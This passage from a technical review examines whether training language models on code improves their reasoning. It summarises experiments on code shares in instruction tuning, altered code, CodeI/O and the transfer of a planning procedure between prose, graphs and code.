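None of the studies that varied the amount of code compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers at each code share. Ma and colleagues compared the two for models trained with and without code, but they used explanations that the researchers supplied. Testing each code share would require models large enough to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, and most of the models in these studies had fewer than 3 billion parameters. The experiment would also have to account for later training, because code in fine-tuning data, the subject of *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), could add to the effect of code in pre-training or make up for its absence.

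## Which features of code carry over, and does a procedure learned in code transfer to prose?

Pre-training takes so much computing that researchers can usually test only a few mixtures of data. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model takes far less, so they can change one feature of the code at a time, or pose the same problem in code and in prose. These experiments are better for testing which features of code matter and whether a skill practiced in code carries over to prose. They provide little evidence about the effect of code in pre-training, because the models had almost certainly seen code already.

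### Code in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. Ma and colleagues got mixed results when they added programming tasks at this stage, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models*, ran a broader test. They took 45,742 conversations between people and chatbots, had GPT-3.5 sort them by subject, and discarded the mathematical ones. From the rest they built three training sets of about 10,000 conversations each, with code shares of 0%, 50% and 100%. They fine-tuned six base models on each set and tested them on 12 tasks in symbol manipulation, logic and arithmetic. These are the average scores, in percent:

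| Base model | No code | 50% code | 100% code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.7 | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.0 | 43.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 42.2 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.3 | 23.7 | 30.0 |

Code raised the average for every model, by 1.5 points for Llama 3 and 10.3 for Mistral, but the gains varied by task. In the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, which Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, symbol manipulation improved the most. The larger Llama 2's score for joining the first letters of words rose by 25.6 points. Programs often take strings apart, so the training data covered similar operations. Logic improved mainly as the share of code rose from 0% to 50%. Scores on arithmetic word problems, including GSM8K, were highest with no code or with half code.

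When the all-code version of Llama 1 13B correctly answered a question that the no-code version got wrong, its answer was in plain text 81.4% of the time. For Llama 2 13B, the figure was 90.7%. These percentages leave out questions that only the no-code version got right, so they describe the form of the corrected answers, not how much the model's reasoning improved. Coding conversations also usually explain the code in words, which makes them closer to the mixed text that Zhao and colleagues kept in all their models than to the standalone programs they removed.

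The kind of code matters too. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) sorted programs by length and by cyclomatic complexity, which measures the number of independent paths through a program's branches and loops, and fine-tuned models on sets of 8,087 examples that differed in length or complexity. Models fine-tuned on code often reasoned better than those fine-tuned on a non-code set, but a model that gained a lot from code at one level of complexity could gain nothing, or get worse, from code at another.

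### Changing one feature at a time

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* goes further by altering the programs themselves. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, collected 120,000 programming requests and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the solutions, split evenly among ten programming languages. They also took 120,000 general requests and responses that contained no code. They used these sets to fine-tune models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and ran 3,331 experiments.

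The first comparison covered four versions of each model: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on code, one on ordinary text and one on an even mixture of the two. Across 14 models, one of the two versions fine-tuned with code did best on 64% of the language and general knowledge tasks and on 86% of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding. If all four versions were equally good, the expected figure would be 50%, so the advantage on language tasks is small. The code and the text also answered different requests, so they differed in subject matter as well as form.

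The more informative comparisons keep the requests the same and rewrite only the solutions. Suppose a solution is this function, which adds up the even numbers in a list:

```python
# Add up the even numbers
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The researchers made 13 kinds of change. Applied to this function, the main ones would look like this:

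| Change | Group | Result for one part of the function |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all spaces and line breaks | structure | `ifn%2==0:total+=n` |
| Turn into pseudocode | structure | `IF n is even THEN add n to total` |
| Turn into a flowchart | structure | `{n even?} --> [add n to total]` |
| Translate into an invented language | structure | `vorp zil % 2 == 0:` |
| Rewrite as numbered steps in prose | structure | "5. If the number is even, add it to the total." |
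| Rename the variables | meaning | `if var_2 % 2 == 0:` |
| Replace the keywords | meaning | `foo n % 2 == 0:` |
| Swap in an unrelated comment | meaning | `# Close the database connection` |

For nearly every change, models fine-tuned on the altered code did worse than models fine-tuned on the original. Changes to structure did more damage than changes to meaning, especially on mathematics and code, and the difference was clearer in larger models. Renaming variables, a change to meaning, was among the less damaging changes, although meaningless names did serious harm in Gao and colleagues' PAL prompts. In a prompt, the names connect the question to its program, and a model with only a few exemplars depends on them more than a fine-tuned model does.

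Results varied within the structural group, though. Pseudocode and flowcharts count as structural changes, yet outside code generation they often did as well as the original code, and sometimes better, with far fewer tokens. Numbered steps in prose generally did worst. The numbered steps, the invented language and the missing whitespace therefore probably lowered the group's average. A visible layout of branches and loops seems to help, whatever the notation. This fits the gains that Chae and colleagues got from pseudocode in prompts.

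Some badly corrupted code stayed competitive. The researchers grouped the 13 versions by how easily a person could read them, and the least readable group often matched or beat the middle one. They suggest that models pick up regular patterns that survive the corruption. The grouping weakens the finding, because three of the six least readable versions changed only the comments and left a working program. The middle group had three versions, one of which was code without whitespace.

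The choice of programming language made little difference, though Python tended to do best on language tasks, and Java and Rust were often among the best on mathematics. Models fine-tuned on one language wrote worse code than models fine-tuned on all ten. The researchers attributed this to variety, but the single-language sets had about 12,000 examples each and the combined set had 120,000, so the amount of data could explain the difference.

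The scores for writing code need some caution because a model awarded them. The small fine-tuned models often failed to produce programs that ran, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a ten-point scale for each problem and grade the answers against it. GPT-4o-mini had also written the training solutions and many of the altered versions, and it may favor answers that resemble its own. The mathematics, language and code-understanding tasks have fixed answers, so this doesn't affect their results. But many of the language tasks are multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, where Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning makes little difference.

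### Working through programs in prose

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CODEI/O*, trained models to work out in prose what a program does, rather than to write programs. Given the function above and the list [3, 4, 7, 10], the model would explain that 4 and 10 are even and that their sum is 14. In the reverse task, it would receive the output 14 and have to find a list that produces it. The first task is in-model simulation, used here as training material.

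Li and colleagues turned about 455,000 code files into standalone functions, generated several inputs for each, and ran the functions to get the true outputs. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the chains of thought, giving 3.5 million examples, about half for each direction. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on these examples and then on a general set of instructions. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the instructions alone, or on 7.7 million raw Python files followed by the instructions.

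The first three columns of numbers below give the average score on 14 tests. Three of those tests ask for a program's input or output, which is exactly what the training practiced, so the last column gives the gain in points on the other 11, calculated from Li and colleagues' detailed results:

| Base model | Instructions only | Raw Python first | CodeI/O first | Gain on the other 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
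| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 54.8 | 54.8 | 57.2 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 49.0 | 51.2 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 Lite 16B | 51.6 | 52.1 | 53.6 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.5 | 59.7 | 60.9 | +0.9 |

Training on CodeI/O beat training on raw Python for all four models. The gain on tests unrelated to code was small, about 1 point for three of the models and 2 for the fourth. For Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek model, more than 60% of the total gain came from the three tests that resemble the training. On the other tests, Qwen had the largest gains, 5.7 points on DROP's questions about passages and 3.0 on GSM8K.

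A version of the data in which DeepSeek-V2.5 got a second attempt at the examples it had answered wrongly raised Qwen's average to 57.7.

Li and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gains. One was that the models improved simply by imitating a stronger model. However, training on a general set of web questions with answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V2.5 helped less than training on CodeI/O. The other was that the training data contained test questions. Only one test had much text that overlapped with the training data, in 21.5% of its questions, and the gains were about the same after they removed those questions.

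In their ablations with Qwen, the average was 56.8 when the training prompt described the function in words and left out the code, nearly the same as the 57.2 with the code. When the model had to write the code instead of a chain of thought, the average was 54.9, no better than instructions alone, although this version had far fewer distinct examples. The prose chains of thought therefore seem to account for most of the gain.

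The chains in the training data did not have to be correct. DeepSeek-V2.5 answered only about half of the examples correctly at first, and Li and colleagues kept the wrong answers. Removing them lowered the average to 56.5, while training on a random half of the data, errors included, gave 56.7. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that prompts kept most of their benefit when the exemplars contained invalid reasoning.

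Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took the same approach with 2.6 million examples that describe a program's execution in step-by-step prose, along with questions about the values of variables. They report consistent improvements for four base models across 20 tests of mathematics, code, logic and algorithms. Like Li and colleagues, they argue that raw code teaches reasoning poorly because its logic is mostly implicit and mixed with details of syntax.

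### One planning problem in three notations

These experiments train and test on different problems, so none of them isolates the transfer of a procedure. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) posed the same problems in prose, as graphs and in code, so that only the notation changed.

Each problem lists the steps of an everyday task, how long each takes, and which steps must come before others. The question is how quickly someone could finish if steps can overlap. To mow a lawn, for example, a person gets the mower out (5 minutes), checks the gas (5) and the parts (15), starts the mower (5), and mows (60). The two checks can happen at the same time, so only the longer one counts, and the answer is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes. In general, the answer is the total time of the slowest path through the steps.

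In the graph version, the model sees a list of which step leads to which, such as

```text
{'1': ['2', '3'], '2': ['4'], '3': ['4'], '4': ['5']}
```

with a time for each step, and must find the longest path. In the code version, it sees a Python function that finds the longest path, along with the function's input, and must work out the output without running it.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 1,364 problems in one notation and tested them on 225 problems in all three. They fine-tuned the models on answers alone, on a stronger model's reasoning, or on the models' own correct solutions. The fourth training method was reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

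Models usually did well in the notation they had practiced, but training on graphs or code alone did not reliably transfer to prose. Reinforcement learning gave the best scores in the practiced notation, though its advantage shrank in the others. Larger models did not transfer any better, and models from the Llama and OLMo families behaved similarly. After graph training, a small Qwen model did not apply what it had learned to a prose problem with the same structure. It added up all the times instead, which would give 90 minutes on the lawn problem.

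### The order of training

Transfer did appear when the model practiced on graphs first and on prose afterwards. Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each step below is one update of the model's parameters, and the scores are for prose problems:

| Training | Prose problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 40 steps of graphs, then 40 of prose | 78.2 |
| 80 steps of prose | 69.8 |
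| 40 steps of prose | 53.8 |
| Graphs and code, then prose | 53.3 |
| 40 steps of prose, then 40 of graphs | 43.1 |
| Graphs and prose mixed together | 38.2 |
| 40 steps of code, then 40 of prose | 38.2 |

The model trained on graphs and then prose solved 19 more of the 225 problems than the model trained on prose alone, a statistically significant difference, even though it had half as much training on prose. It also matched the score of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that had no special training.

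One likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards the model only when its answer is correct, so a model that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. The model learned the graph problems much faster, perhaps because the notation shows only the structure. A model that can already compare paths should succeed more often when it starts on prose. Lin and colleagues found that rewards during the prose stage rose in a pattern closer to that of graph training than to that of prose training from scratch.

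Their examples fit this explanation. On the lawn problem, the model trained only on prose followed only the path through the gas check and answered 75 minutes. The model trained on graphs first worked out both paths, 75 and 85 minutes, and chose the longer.

In the reverse order, training on graphs seems to have undone some of the earlier training on prose. The model solved 53.8% of the prose problems after 40 steps of training on prose, but only 43.1% after another 40 steps on graphs. Mixing the two notations may have failed because the two kinds of training interfered, as Lin and colleagues suggest.

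Starting with code failed because the small model solved only about a third of the code problems after 40 steps, so it had little to carry over to prose. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether a procedure mastered in code would transfer. The larger models provide better evidence because they learned to solve the code problems but generally still did not solve more prose problems.

The benefit of starting with symbols was less consistent elsewhere. OLMo-2-7B solved 63.1% of the prose problems after training on graphs and then prose, and 61.3% after training on prose alone, a difference of four problems. The gap was larger, 56.9% against 43.1%, on the same problems rewritten in African American English, a dialect that neither training set contained. On competition mathematics, starting with Python versions of the problems raised the small Qwen model's score from 38.5% to 43.5%.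 It also raised the mathematics-trained model's score on physics problems from 13.5% to 23.0%. When the training was on physics, starting with code made almost no difference to either score. Starting with symbols did not help with ordinary fine-tuning on answers.

Lin and colleagues also asked whether the model succeeds on a problem because it has practiced many roughly similar ones or a few very similar ones. They treated each problem as a graph, with a set $S$ of timed steps and a set $D$ of dependencies between them, and measured the similarity of a training problem $b$ and a test problem $t$ as

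$$0.4\,J(S_b,S_t)+0.6\,J(D_b,D_t)$$

Here $J$ is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. The first term compares the times of the steps, and the second, which has more weight, compares how the steps depend on each other. Success correlated more strongly with the similarity of the closest training problems than with the number of similar ones. The paper concludes that the model transfers by analogy, but for the model trained on graphs and then prose the correlations were 0.265 and 0.245, too close to favor either measure.

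### Transfer between subjects

Reinforcement learning on programming can also improve other kinds of reasoning, depending on the model and the test. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on programming problems helped an instruction-tuned model on most tasks in other subjects. It hurt a base model in those subjects, partly because the model kept to the rigid format of code, which made its answers hard to extract. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), training a 32-billion-parameter model on one subject reliably improved its results on easier tests in others, such as MATH-500, but did little for harder ones, such as the AIME. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the model acquired in pre-training.

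The exercises do not have to involve code. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models that were trained on algorithmic tasks improved substantially at algebra and geometry, which the researchers take as a sign that skill in following procedures generalizes across mathematics.

### Regular text, procedures or ordered steps

Code may help simply because it is regular text that a model can learn easily. Zhao and colleagues note that models often end up predicting code better than web text. The corrupted programs that stayed competitive also fit this explanation, since they kept much of their regularity. But if regularity were enough, raw Python files should have helped Li and colleagues' models, yet they changed the averages by between −0.3 and +0.5 points. Those models had already seen plenty of code in pre-training, so the result is evidence against the value of adding more raw code, and weaker evidence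 about the value of a first exposure to code.

Another explanation is that code teaches procedures, which the model can then use in prose. The best evidence for this is Lin and colleagues' model that was trained on graphs and then on prose. Its success on individual prose problems also correlated more closely with the results of graph training than with those of prose training (0.526 against 0.353). The main evidence against it is that training on code or graphs alone did not transfer, and a procedure learned in symbols helped only after the model had also practiced it in prose. Li and colleagues' finding that wrong chains did no harm also fits poorly with this explanation, because a model learning a procedure should do worse if it sees the procedure carried out incorrectly half of the time.

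The remaining possibility is that code teaches a model to work in ordered steps. The CodeI/O ablations support this, since the gain depended on the prose chains and hardly on seeing the code. Zhao and colleagues' results with structured mathematical texts support it too. But writing out steps is not enough. Lin and colleagues' graph-trained model laid out the steps of a prose problem with all their dependencies, then used addition every time. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, numbered prose steps in the same order as the program were generally the least useful version of the training data.

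That last result may conflict less with CodeI/O than it appears to. The numbered steps are instructions for writing a program, such as "define a function" and "check whether the number is even", and don't show the instructions being carried out. The chains in CodeI/O trace a program on particular values through to an answer. A model trained only on the instructions gets no practice in keeping track of intermediate results, which solving a problem in steps requires.
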